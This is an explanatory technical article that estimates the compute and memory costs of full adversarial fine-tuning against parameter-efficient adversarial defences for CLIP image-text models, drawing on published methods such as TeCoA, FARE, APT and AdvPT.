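# The cost of adversarial training and of parameter-efficient adversarial defences for large image-text models

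## What are the two kinds of defence, and how is their cost measured?

Adversarial training teaches a machine-learning model to resist inputs that someone has altered to fool it. Throughout training, a program attacks the current version of the model, and the model learns from the altered inputs. The method is widely used. According to *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025), it often adds 5 to 10 times more computation.

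The extra computation is most burdensome for large pretrained models such as CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021 and which matches images to text. Researchers mostly make CLIP robust in one of two ways. Full adversarial fine-tuning runs adversarial training on every weight of the pretrained image encoder. Parameter-efficient defences leave those weights unchanged and train a small addition, which can be a prompt, an adapter or a low-rank update. Papers on these defences tend to emphasise how few parameters they train, but training fewer parameters does not necessarily reduce computation.

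### How CLIP classifies an image

CLIP consists of two neural networks, an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained the pair on 400 million captioned images from the internet, so that the embedding of an image points in nearly the same direction as the embedding of its caption. Cosine similarity measures how closely the two directions match, and is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

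To classify a photograph with CLIP, a user writes one sentence per class, such as "a photo of a dog". CLIP computes the similarity between the image and each sentence and multiplies it by a constant, the inverse of a learned "temperature". A softmax then turns the results into probabilities that sum to 1. Radford and colleagues capped the constant at 100. The similarities below are invented, and the probabilities are calculated from them using a constant of 100.

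| Sentence | Similarity, original image | Probability | Similarity, altered image | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a photo of a dog | 0.28 | 95.2% | 0.25 | 11.9% |
| a photo of a cat | 0.25 | 4.7% | 0.27 | 88.0% |
| a photo of a truck | 0.20 | 0.03% | 0.20 | 0.08% |

The class sentences do not depend on the image, so Radford and colleagues ran them through the text encoder once and reused the embeddings for every image. A method that keeps changing the text side during training cannot reuse embeddings in this way.

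CLIP comes in several sizes. In a name like ViT-B/16, "ViT" stands for vision transformer, "B" for base, and 16 for the side, in pixels, of the squares into which the encoder cuts the image. Sun, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *EVA-CLIP*, give these parameter counts:

| Model | Image encoder | Text encoder | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 86 million | 63 million | 149 million |
| ViT-L/14 | 304 million | 124 million | 428 million |
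| ViT-H/14 (OpenCLIP, an open reproduction) | 632 million | 354 million | 1.0 billion |

Much of the robustness literature uses ViT-B/32. It has about as many weights as ViT-B/16 but takes much less compute to run, because it divides a 224×224-pixel image into 49 squares rather than 196.

### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input altered within a small limit so that the model gets it wrong. The perturbation limit, ε, is the most that any pixel value may change. At ε = 1/255, each colour value can change by at most one step on the usual 0–255 scale, which a person will not notice.

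Plain CLIP has almost no resistance to this. In *Complementary Text-Guided Attention for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Zhang and Xu (2026) measured an average accuracy over 16 datasets of 64.42% on unaltered images and 4.90% under attack at ε = 1/255. The invented table helps show why. With a multiplier of 100, shifts of two or three hundredths in similarity are enough to turn a confident "dog" into a confident "cat".

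The standard formulation of adversarial training comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. With a limit on each pixel, it reads:

> min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image and y is its correct label (for CLIP, the sentence naming the right class). The perturbation δ holds one number for every colour value in the image, and ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε keeps each number between −ε and +ε. L is the loss, which grows as the model gives less probability to the correct label. E is the average over the training data, and θ is the set of parameters that training may change. The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem of finding the perturbation that raises the loss most, and the outer minimisation is the trainer's problem of finding the θ that keeps the loss low even under that perturbation. In full adversarial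 fine-tuning, θ covers the whole image encoder, while in a parameter-efficient defence it covers only the small set of added parameters.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so training relies on an approximation called projected gradient descent, or PGD. It repeats one update:

> xᵗ⁺¹ = Π ( xᵗ + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y) ) )

The image after t steps is xᵗ. The gradient ∇ₓL measures how changing each pixel value would affect the loss, and "sign" keeps only the direction that raises it, plus or minus. The step size is α. The projection Π brings any value more than ε from the original back within that limit. For example, if a pixel value starts at 120, with ε = 4/255, α = 2/255 and a positive gradient at every step, it goes to 122, then to 124. The next step would make it 126, but the projection returns it to 124.

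PGD-K means K such steps, each of which needs its own gradient from the network. Yu and colleagues trained with PGD-2 and tested with PGD-100. The evidence for trusting such a simple attack is empirical. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They used small networks and small images (the MNIST and CIFAR10 datasets), and they conjectured that no other gradient-based attack does much better.

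### Clean and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack at a stated ε. Reports of robust accuracy need to name the attack because the figure is an upper estimate. If PGD fails to find a harmful perturbation, a better attack may still find one.

AutoAttack is the usual stronger test. It combines four attacks that need no hand-tuning: two variants of PGD that adjust their step size automatically, one method that searches for the smallest harmful perturbation, and one that uses no gradients. An adaptive attack is stronger in a different way, because its designer knows the defence and builds the attack around it. If the defence learns a prompt, the attacker has access to that prompt.

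The measured accuracy of a defence depends heavily on the attack used. Yu and colleagues' best defence kept 44.46% accuracy under PGD, 42.40% under their adaptive attack and 31.41% under AutoAttack, all at ε = 1/255. They retuned a training setting for the AutoAttack run, so the last figure comes from a slightly different model. The adaptive attack was meant to be the worst case, yet it did less damage than the off-the-shelf AutoAttack, and Yu and colleagues concede that their adaptive attacks may need refinement. They also tested a defence that corrects images at test time and needs no training. It scored 41.14% under PGD, close to their own method, but 6.97% under AutoAttack, which shows that a weak attack can make a training-free defence look nearly as good as a trained one.

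### What the small additions change

A text prompt replaces the hand-written words around a class name, such as "a photo of a", with a few trainable vectors. The text encoder receives these vectors in place of word embeddings. Training updates only the vectors and leaves both encoders frozen. For a text encoder 512 numbers wide, sixteen vectors contain 8,192 trainable parameters.

A visual prompt does the same on the image side. It is either a pattern of trainable pixels added to every image or a few extra trainable tokens that the image encoder processes along with the squares of the image.

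An adapter is a small trainable module attached to the frozen model. In the simplest design, two small layers transform the finished image embedding and add the result to the original in a chosen proportion. *Tip-Adapter* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier method, CLIP-Adapter, that uses this design. Other adapters sit between the layers inside an encoder.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer computes with W + BA. If W is 768 by 768, it holds 589,824 numbers, while B and A at rank 8 hold 12,288 in total, about 2% as many. After training, an engineer can store W + BA as a single matrix, and the model then runs as fast as before.

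### Measures of cost

"Efficient" can refer to at least eight different quantities in this literature.

| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Tunable parameters | The numbers that training may change, as distinct from all those the model uses |
| Computation | Arithmetic operations (FLOPs), or multiples of F, the computation of one forward pass of one image through the image encoder |
| Peak memory | The most GPU memory that training occupies at any moment |
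| Wall-clock time | Hours from start to finish on stated hardware |
| Epochs | Complete passes through the training set |
| Image presentations | Training images times epochs |
| Storage per task | Disk space for each further task the model learns |
| Cost at inference | Computation or time per image once training is over |

Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues (2021), in *The Efficiency Misnomer*, argue that none of these measures is enough by itself, and that authors can misrepresent a model, perhaps without knowing it, by reporting only the favourable ones. For example, CLIP's ViT-L/14 model has 428 million parameters whether it reads images at 224 or 336 pixels, but it has to process 576 squares per image at the larger size, compared with 256 at the smaller.

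Epochs mislead when training sets differ in size. A common small benchmark takes 16 images from each of the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard photograph collection. Two hundred epochs on those 16,000 images make 3.2 million presentations, the same as two and a half epochs on the full 1.28 million. (CLIP's own pretraining, at 32 epochs on 400 million pairs, took 12.8 billion.)

People pay for wall-clock time, but it depends on the machine and the quality of the code. When Yu and colleagues optimised the implementation of one of their earlier defences without changing the method, they cut its training memory by 23.37% and reported a 14.94% gain in training efficiency. Counting FLOPs avoids that problem but leaves out how well the operations run in parallel and how long the chip waits for memory. *Design Automation for Fast, Lightweight, and Effective Deep Learning Models* (2022) points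 out that authors also define FLOPs inconsistently.

Peak memory includes the weights and the intermediate results that training must keep to compute gradients. These results can take up more memory than the weights. The clearest benefit of a small parameter count is in storage. At two bytes per number, a separate copy of the ViT-B/16 image encoder for each task takes about 172 megabytes, while a prompt of 8,192 numbers takes 16 kilobytes. Inference cost matters for any heavily used model. Dehghani and colleagues cite 2019 estimates from NVIDIA and Amazon that inference makes up 80 to 90% of machine-learning workload.

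Training time and the number of trained parameters can rank methods in opposite orders. Zhang and colleagues timed several methods on the 16-image benchmark with one RTX 3090 graphics card, in ordinary training without attacks. CoOp, the best-known text prompt, took 14 hours 40 minutes and reached 62.95% accuracy. Tip-Adapter-F, which stores the embedding of every training image and then tunes the stored values, took 5 minutes and reached 65.51%. CoOp trains roughly 8,000 parameters, while *Not All Features Matter* (2023) reports 16.3 million for Tip-Adapter-F, about 2,000 times as many.

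CoOp took longer to train partly because it ran for 200 epochs, against 20 for Tip-Adapter-F. But CLIP-Adapter also ran for 200 epochs and took 50 minutes. The rest of the gap arises because CoOp's prompt changes at every step, so it has to run the class sentences through the text encoder and backpropagate through it each time, while the other two methods reuse stored text embeddings. Zhang and colleagues also report far slower inference for CoOp, 299.64 milliseconds against 10.59 for CLIP-Adapter. That slowdown looks avoidable, since the prompt no longer changes after training and its class embeddings could also be stored.

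A comparison with full fine-tuning is more useful for choosing between the two kinds of defence. *Skip Tuning* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares it with CoOp, again without attacks, using the same batch size and ten epochs for both. CoOp trained 1/51,200 as many parameters as full fine-tuning, but used 6.3% less memory and took 15.8% less time.

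## Does training fewer parameters reduce the computation in adversarial training?

Training fewer parameters reduces the computation in adversarial training only slightly. Most of the computation goes into building the attack, which requires gradients through the whole image encoder even if the encoder's weights are frozen. Freezing them removes only one calculation at the end of each training step. When there are many classes, training a text prompt can take several times more computation than full adversarial fine-tuning, even though the prompt has the fewest trainable parameters.

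The formulas below are estimates that come from counting operations, in multiples of F (one forward pass of one image through the image encoder).

### The cost of one training step

Nearly all the arithmetic in a neural network is multiplication by weight matrices, so we can compare the computation by looking at one matrix W with N rows and N columns. The count of operations below comes from *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a study of LoRA in language models by the AI company Thinking Machines.

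1. In the forward pass, the layer multiplies its input by W. This takes N² multiply-adds.
2. In the backward pass, the program calculates how the loss would change with the layer's input, so that it can carry on to the layer before. This takes another N².
3. The program also calculates how the loss would change with each weight in W. This takes N² more.

An ordinary training step therefore takes about 3F of computation per image: F for the forward pass, F for the gradients of the activations (the intermediate results that pass between layers) and F for the gradients of the weights. The research group Epoch AI also found that a backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass in deep networks trained in large batches. It found an exception in the first layer, where the two passes take the same amount because ordinary training doesn't need gradients with respect to the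 pixels. An attack does need those gradients, so its backward pass continues to the image.

An attack step changes the image but not the weights, so it needs only the first two calculations. It takes 2F, and PGD-K takes 2KF. The program then runs the adversarial image through the encoder once more, which takes another F, and updates the trainable parameters. The computation needed for that update depends on where those parameters are in the model.

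In full adversarial fine-tuning, the update needs both kinds of gradient, for a total of (2K+3)F. LoRA doesn't need the gradient for the large matrix W, but backpropagation still has to pass through the later layers to reach the thin matrices in the early ones, so the total is about (2K+2)F. A visual prompt requires the same amount of computation, because it enters with the image and backpropagation has to pass through the whole encoder to reach it. A text prompt lies outside the image encoder, so its update needs no backward pass there. The total is (2K+1)F for the image side, plus the computation on the text side.

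| Method | Cost per image | No attack (K=0) | K=3 | K=10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full adversarial fine-tuning | (2K+3)F | 3F | 9F | 23F |
| LoRA or visual prompt | (2K+2)F | 2F | 8F | 22F |
| Text prompt, image side only | (2K+1)F | 1F | 7F | 21F |

Without an attack, LoRA needs about two-thirds of the computation of full fine-tuning, as the first column of numbers shows, which explains its reputation for saving computation. Thinking Machines give the same figure. But the attack adds the same 2KF to both methods, so the saving shrinks to 11% with three attack steps and 4% with ten. LoRA's matrices reduce the saving further. At rank 8 in an encoder 768 numbers wide, they add at most about 0.04F to each attack step and 0.06F to the update, or 0.19F in all for K=3. Merging the matrices into W before each attack can avoid most of this extra computation.

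Researchers who build these defences count the attack's computation in the same way. Li, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *One Prompt Word is Enough to Boost Adversarial Robustness*, introduced Adversarial Prompt Tuning (APT), which trains a text prompt against PGD-3 while both encoders stay frozen. In their efficiency analysis, they count K forward and K backward passes of the image encoder for a K-step attack. The update then takes one forward pass of each encoder and one backward pass of the text encoder. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models*, object to visual prompts because generating the adversarial examples still takes complete passes through the image encoder, however few parameters the prompts have.

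A visual prompt can also require more computation than full fine-tuning, depending on its loss function. The version that Li and colleagues used as a baseline trains on both the clean and the adversarial image. The clean image needs its own forward and backward pass, which adds 2F and brings the total to (2K+4)F. With three attack steps, that is 10F, compared with 9F for full adversarial fine-tuning on adversarial images alone. If the prompt consists of extra tokens instead of pixels, F also grows. ViT-B/32 processes 50 tokens per image (49 squares and one summary token), so five more tokens increase F by about 10%.

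### A saving that comes from the code

Some comparisons will show a larger gap than the table does. In PyTorch, which most researchers use, the default backward call computes gradients for every parameter marked as trainable. If a programmer uses that call inside the attack, full adversarial fine-tuning computes all the weight gradients at each attack step and discards them. Each step then takes 3F, and the total rises to (3K+3)F, which is 12F for K=3 and 33F for K=10.

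A frozen encoder avoids this waste automatically, because none of its weights are marked as trainable. LoRA, at 8F and 22F, then appears to save a third of the computation regardless of the number of attack steps. Full fine-tuning can achieve most of that saving too if the programmer requests only the image gradient during the attack, which is usually a one-line change. A reported speed-up of about a third over full adversarial fine-tuning may therefore come mostly from how the attack was coded rather than from the smaller parameter count, and readers can check this in the attack code.

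### The text encoder can cost more than the attack

Each update to a trainable text prompt changes all the class sentences, so they need another forward and backward pass through the text encoder. This is also why CoOp was slow to train. Full adversarial fine-tuning of the image encoder can avoid these passes by using stored embeddings of the sentences.

Let G be the cost of one forward pass of one sentence, C the number of classes and b the number of images in a batch. Each update takes C forward passes and C backward passes through the activations, at a cost of about 2CG. The images in the batch share this work, so the cost per image is:

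> 2CG / b

In the APT analysis, the text encoder's "one forward pass" covers all C sentences, or 1,000 for ImageNet.

In prompt tuning, the text encoder is frozen but still has to run forwards and backwards at every update, because the trainable prompt sits at its input. *Language-Image Alignment with Fixed Text Encoders* (2025) describes a method that also freezes the text encoder, but nothing trainable feeds into it, so the paper's compute estimate reasonably leaves the encoder out.

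The size of the term depends on the ratio G/F, which follows from the sizes of the two encoders. In ViT-B/32, the image encoder applies about 87 million weights to each of its 50 tokens, for roughly 4.4 billion multiply-adds. The text encoder is smaller but processes 77 positions per sentence, so it needs about 2.9 billion, and the ratio is 0.66.

The text figure comes from the same kind of count. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (Char, Domingo-Enrich and Balestriero, 2026) describes the standard text encoder as 12 layers, each 512 numbers wide. These layers hold about 38 million weights (most of the other 25 million parameters form a vocabulary table, which the program looks up without multiplying). Multiplying 38 million by 77 positions gives 2.9 billion. *SuperCLIP* (2025) reports 2.911 billion from a standard counting tool.

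The text encoder takes a smaller share of the computation when the image encoder is larger. Char and colleagues found that replacing the standard text encoder of a ViT-B/16 model with a much smaller one cut total operations by 12.6%, with the image encoder accounting for 98% of the remainder. These figures imply a G/F of about 0.17 for the original model. For a large CLIP model, *SuperCLIP* gives 59.7 billion operations for the image encoder and 6.5 billion for the text encoder, a G/F of 0.11.

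The next table applies these ratios to 1,000 classes, a batch of 32 and three attack steps. Full adversarial fine-tuning with stored text embeddings takes 9F in every row.

| Image encoder | G/F | Text work per image | Total for a text prompt | Classes at which the prompt costs as much as full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 0.66 | 41F | 48F | about 49 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.17 | 10.5F | 17.5F | about 190 |
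| ViT-L | 0.11 | 7F | 14F | about 290 |

On the image side, a text prompt saves 2F per image relative to full fine-tuning, so it uses less computation overall only when 2CG/b is below 2F. The last column follows from this condition. The number of attack steps cancels out.

Li and colleagues used ViT-B/32 with a batch size of 32 on 11 datasets. By this estimate, APT requires less computation per image than full adversarial fine-tuning on only three of them, which are EuroSAT's satellite photographs (10 classes, 7.4F), Oxford Pets (37 classes, 8.5F) and DTD's textures (47 classes, 8.9F). It requires about 23F on the scene dataset SUN397, which has 397 classes, and 48F on ImageNet. On ImageNet, APT trains 8,192 parameters, about one ten-thousandth as many as the image encoder has, but requires five times as much computation as full adversarial fine-tuning.

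Partial adversarial fine-tuning, another baseline in the same experiments, trains more parameters but uses less computation. It drops the text encoder and trains one linear layer on top of the frozen image embeddings. For ImageNet, that layer has about 512,000 parameters, some 60 times as many as the APT prompt. Training it takes about 7F of computation per image.

Careful programming can make the text term much smaller. On ViT-B/32, increasing the batch size from 32 to 512 reduces it from 41F to 2.6F, although the model then gets one-sixteenth as many updates per epoch. Padding after the end-of-sentence marker can also be removed without changing the result, because CLIP's text encoder outputs the value at that marker, which depends only on the marker and the positions before it. If sixteen prompt vectors and a class name fill about 25 of the 77 positions, cutting off the rest reduces the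 41F to roughly 13F.

The term grows if the code recomputes the text embeddings at every attack step, which adds about 62F per image on ImageNet with K=3. This is unnecessary because the prompt stays constant during the attack, so one set of embeddings can serve all K steps. Li and colleagues also tried an attack that alters the prompt along with the image. It requires K extra forward and backward passes of the text encoder, which add about 124F, and training with it made the prompt no more robust than training with the ordinary attack.

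### Caching the attack

A frozen image encoder does offer one large saving. It always gives the same embedding for the same image, so if the attack does not depend on the prompt either, the program can attack each training image once, store the resulting embedding and reuse it in every epoch. Over E epochs, the cost per training image changes as follows:

> fresh attacks: E × [ (2K+1)F + 2CG/b ]
>
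> cached embeddings: (2K+1)F + E × 2CG/b

The attack moves outside the multiplication by E, while the text work stays inside it.

AdvPT, the method of Zhang, Ma and colleagues, works this way. Its PGD-10 attack pushes the altered image's embedding away from the original's and does not use text. The program stores the adversarial embeddings and discards the image encoder before prompt training begins. Because the attack also needs the original embedding, it takes 22F per image instead of the 21F given by the formula.

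AdvPT trains for 100 epochs at batch size 32 on most datasets. For Oxford Pets with ViT-B/16, the estimated computation is 61F per training image, with 22F for the attack and 39F for all the text work. Repeating the attack in every epoch would raise the total to about 2,240F. This gap is consistent with the reported training time, which is at least ten times shorter than for ordinary adversarial training. On ImageNet, AdvPT trains for only five epochs, at batch size 512, and caching reduces the estimate from 113F to 25F. Caching cannot reduce computation by a factor greater than the number of epochs, so short training runs gain the least.

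Text computation also limits the savings. APT normally attacks the latest prompt, which rules out caching. Li and colleagues also tested a version that always attacks the fixed sentence "a photo of a [CLASS]", and they note that its results could be cached. The next table applies the formula to their 16-image training runs with ViT-B/32, K=3 and a batch size of 32. The column for full adversarial fine-tuning assumes the same number of epochs, though it might need fewer.

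| Dataset | Classes | Epochs | Full adversarial fine-tuning | Text prompt, fresh attacks | Text prompt, cached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | 10 | 200 | 1,800F | 1,480F | 90F |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 50 | 450F | 2,410F | 2,070F |

Caching saves 94% of the computation on EuroSAT and 14% on ImageNet, where the attack was never the main expense.

Cached embeddings need little storage. An embedding of 512 numbers takes about one kilobyte at two bytes per number, so all of ImageNet would need 1.3 gigabytes. The main drawback is that the prompt learns from attacks on the model as it stood before training, whereas adversarial training usually attacks the current model. Li and colleagues found their cacheable version much less effective. Caching also fixes the crop and orientation of each image, unless the program stores several versions of it.

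LoRA and full fine-tuning cannot reuse embeddings, because every update changes the encoder that produces them. Updating a visual prompt also changes the embeddings, but the visual-prompt baseline of Li and colleagues could store and reuse its adversarial images, because its attack does not use the prompt. This would reduce the computation from 10F to 4F in every epoch after the first.

### When fewer trainable parameters save memory

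Training fewer parameters can save a lot of memory, but how much depends on the size of the model. During training, a GPU holds the weights, their gradients, the optimizer state and the activations needed for the backward pass. The first three grow with the number of parameters, while the activations grow with the number of images in the batch and the number of tokens per image.

A common setup stores some numbers in two bytes and others in four, and uses the optimizer Adam, which keeps two running averages for every trainable parameter. Each trainable parameter takes about 16 bytes of memory, compared with two for a frozen parameter. The 16 bytes consist of two for the working weight, two for its gradient, four for a more precise copy of the weight, and eight for the two averages.

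| | 86-million-parameter image encoder | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| All parameters trainable | 1.4 GB | 112 GB |
| All parameters frozen | 0.2 GB | 14 GB |
| Saving | 1.2 GB | 98 GB |

Freezing the larger model's weights lets it fit on a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. Full training needs 112 gigabytes before activations, while the frozen weights take 14 and leave plenty of room for them. A LoRA with 20 million parameters adds only about 0.3 gigabytes. Thinking Machines say that full fine-tuning of language models usually needs around ten times as many chips as running the model, while LoRA needs only slightly more than running it.

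For an encoder the size of ViT-B/16, 1.2 gigabytes is a modest amount next to the activations. As a rough estimate, each layer keeps 16 sets of 768 numbers for every token. Eight of these come from the wide middle part of the layer's feed-forward block, three from the attention mechanism's queries, keys and values, and the rest from inputs and outputs along the way. With 197 tokens, 12 layers and two bytes per number, this makes 58 megabytes per image. A batch of 32 needs 1.9 gigabytes and a batch of 256 needs 15. (The estimate assumes an efficient attention routine that does not store its full table of token-to-token scores.)

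LoRA then saves a little over a third of total memory on this encoder at batch size 32, and about 7% at 256. Attack steps do not change these percentages, because the program can discard each step's activations before starting the next.

Published measurements also show that memory does not simply follow the parameter count. When Char and colleagues gave the ViT-B/16 model a smaller text encoder, the parameter count fell by 30.7% but peak memory fell by only 17%. Sun and colleagues trained every parameter of a base-size model, but cut memory per GPU from 33 to 16 gigabytes by hiding half of each image's tokens and using a more efficient attention routine. The time for 40 million samples also fell, from 132 minutes to 55.

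Freezing weights somewhat reduces the activations that must be stored. The program needs a layer's input to compute the gradient of that layer's weights, so when the weights are frozen it can drop about six of the sixteen sets of activations. LoRA has to keep most of those six to compute the gradients of its own matrices.

Training a text prompt can also take a lot of memory, because the backward pass through the text encoder needs activations for every class sentence. By the same count, leaving out inputs that the backward pass doesn't need, each sentence of 77 positions takes about 9.5 megabytes, so 1,000 classes take about 9.5 gigabytes regardless of batch size. Full adversarial fine-tuning of ViT-B/32 on a batch of 32 images would need about 2 gigabytes.

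Saving memory can indirectly save computation. When activations do not fit in memory, engineers often use gradient checkpointing, in which the program discards most activations and recomputes them during the backward pass. This adds roughly one forward pass to every backward pass, so the computation for full adversarial fine-tuning rises from (2K+3)F to (3K+4)F, or from 9F to 13F with three attack steps. If freezing the weights frees enough memory to avoid checkpointing, it also avoids this extra computation. This saving is much more likely with a 7-billion-parameter model than with an 86-million-parameter encoder.

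Spare memory may also leave room for larger batches, which tend to use more of a GPU's capacity. Epoch AI measured common architectures and found that GPUs mostly ran at 30% to 75% of their theoretical speed, so two training runs with the same number of operations can differ in duration by a factor of 2.5.

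## What has adversarial training of large image-text models cost so far?

In its usual form, full adversarial fine-tuning of a CLIP model takes well under 1% of the computation used to pretrain it. Adversarial training from random weights has taken about as much computation as CLIP's pretraining, and has produced a much more robust model.

Fine-tuning came first. *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models* (Mao, Geng and colleagues, 2022) introduced TeCoA, which trains on ImageNet. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) introduced FARE, which uses the same images without their labels. The methods in *Robustifying Zero-Shot Vision Language Models by Subspaces Alignment* (Dong, Koniusz and colleagues, 2025) and *AGFT* (2026) also train on ImageNet. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced AdvFLYP, which trains on captioned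 web images instead.

Two projects have instead trained on billions of images. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) used a method called AdvXL to train robust image encoders from random weights (*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*). A team with some of the same members then trained ΔCLIP, a complete CLIP-style model (Wang and colleagues, *Double Visual Defense*).

| Method | Image encoder | Starting checkpoint | Training images | Presentations | Attack in training | Hardware and time |
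|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA (2022) | ViT-B/32 | CLIP | ImageNet | 12.8 million | PGD-2 | – |
| FARE (2024) | ViT-L/14 | CLIP | ImageNet | 2.6 million | PGD-10 | – |
| Subspace alignment (2025) | ViT-B/32 | CLIP | ImageNet | 1.28 million per epoch | PGD-3 | 8 A100 GPUs, 96 minutes per epoch |
| AGFT (2026) | ViT-B/32 | CLIP | ImageNet | 12.8 million | PGD-2 | – |
| AdvFLYP (2026) | ViT-B/32 | CLIP | 1 million web images | 1 million per epoch | PGD | 1 A100 GPU |
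| AdvXL (2024) | ViT-H/14 | none | DataComp-1B, ImageNet | 5.16 billion | PGD-2, then PGD-3 | – |
| ΔCLIP (2025) | ViT-H/14 | none | DataComp-1B | 5.76 billion | PGD-2, then PGD-3, then PGD-4 | TPU v4-512 pod, about a week |

Dashes mark missing figures. DataComp-1B is a public collection of about 1.3 billion captioned web images. CLIP's pretraining used 12.8 billion image presentations. TeCoA used 0.1% of that number, FARE 0.02% and ΔCLIP 45%.

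### TeCoA and FARE

For each ImageNet photograph, text-guided contrastive adversarial training (TeCoA) searches for a perturbation that makes CLIP match the photograph to the wrong class sentence. It then updates the image encoder so that the altered photograph matches the right sentence, while the text encoder stays frozen. Mao and colleagues wanted the robustness to carry over to "zero-shot" datasets, whose images and classes were not used in fine-tuning. TeCoA raised CLIP's robustness by more than 31 percentage points, averaged over ImageNet and 15 such datasets.

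The TeCoA run lasted ten epochs. With PGD-2, each presentation takes 7F by the pass count in the previous section, compared with 3F in ordinary pretraining. The run therefore took an estimated 0.23% of the computation used to pretrain the same image encoder.

Schlarmann and colleagues found two faults in TeCoA. It trains against the sentences for 1,000 ImageNet classes, which can distort how the encoder represents everything else. Its loss also uses cosine similarity, which ignores the length of an embedding, while some systems built on CLIP depend on that length. FARE avoids both by dropping the text:

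> min over φ of Σ max over ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖²

Here φ is the encoder in training, φ₀ is a frozen copy of the original, x is a clean image and z is the same image after alteration. The loss is the squared distance between the new encoder's embedding of the altered image and the original encoder's embedding of the clean one. If training could bring this loss to zero, the new encoder would reproduce CLIP's embeddings exactly, and every system built on CLIP could use it without retraining.

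FARE ran for only two epochs but used PGD-10. Schlarmann and colleagues reasoned that two or three attack steps are enough in a 300-epoch run, while a short run may need stronger attacks to compensate. They estimate that FARE took about 0.2% of the compute used to pretrain CLIP. Counting passes gives a similar figure of 0.16%. FARE used 0.02% as many presentations as pretraining, and each one took 24F (23F for PGD-10 training and one more pass for the original embedding), eight times as much compute as in pretraining.

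FARE took 48F per training image against TeCoA's 70F, but it trained a much larger encoder. Multiplying weights by tokens, as before, gives about 78 billion multiply-adds for one pass of ViT-L/14 and 4.4 billion for ViT-B/32. A FARE run on the larger model therefore takes about 12 times as much computation as the original TeCoA run. Schlarmann and colleagues considered this too much computation for choosing training settings, so they chose them on ViT-B/32 instead.

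They also retrained TeCoA on ViT-L/14 with the same budget as FARE, which allows a direct comparison. These are average accuracies over 13 zero-shot datasets:

| Encoder | ε in training | Clean | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | none | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 2/255 | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE | 2/255 | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA | 4/255 | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
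| FARE | 4/255 | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

Short fine-tuning takes little computation but substantially reduces clean accuracy. At ε = 4/255, TeCoA loses 19 points of clean accuracy and FARE loses 12. TeCoA still has higher robust accuracy on ImageNet itself, whose labels it used in training, at 44.3% against FARE's 33.3%.

The encoder from one FARE run can be used in many systems. Schlarmann and colleagues put it into LLaVA, a chatbot that processes images with CLIP's encoder, without retraining anything else. Under attack at 4/255, LLaVA's average score on four captioning and question-answering tasks rose from 1.0 to 26.3, while its average on clean images fell from 76.2 to 65.0.

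### Fine-tuning in 2025 and 2026

The standard budget has hardly changed since 2022. AGFT uses the same model, number of epochs and number of attack steps as TeCoA. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) reports results under TeCoA's regime (PGD-2 at 1/255) and FARE's (PGD-10 at 2/255). FARE's regime takes 3.3 times as much compute for the same number of epochs. The method in *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) also uses ImageNet, but trains on broad categories as well as specific ones, and improves robustness over FARE by 6.4% on average.

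Much of the recent progress has come from changing the loss function. A new loss often needs extra passes through the encoder, which aren't included in a count of epochs or attack steps. The fuller version of AdvFLYP, for example, penalises the encoder if its embedding of an adversarial image drifts too far from its embedding of the clean image or from the original encoder's embedding of the same adversarial image. These two comparisons add 4F per image, assuming that training also sends gradients through the clean image. With a two-step attack, compute per image would rise from 7F to 11F, a bigger increase than adding a third attack step would cause.

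Timings from Dong and colleagues suggest that computing a loss can take far more compute than the attack. Their method makes 20 augmented copies of each image and 20 reworded versions of each class sentence, then compares the two groups as subspaces (roughly, the directions that each group's embeddings span). An epoch took 96 minutes on eight A100s, or 12.8 GPU-hours, so ten epochs would take 128 GPU-hours.

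Plain adversarial fine-tuning with PGD-3 should be much quicker. At 9F per image, an epoch on ViT-B/32 needs about 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations, which eight A100s could finish in under three minutes at 30% of their peak speed. Loading and decoding the images would add to that, but most of the 96 minutes probably went on the augmented copies and the subspace calculations. When Dong and colleagues computed the subspaces with a standard matrix decomposition, an epoch took 171.5 minutes. Their faster approximation also gave slightly higher average accuracy under AutoAttack, 42.18% compared with 40.47%.

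Reported training times usually leave out the search for good settings. Dong and colleagues tried 25 combinations of settings on 1% of ImageNet. If each trial ran for as many epochs as the final run, the search took a quarter as much compute as that run.

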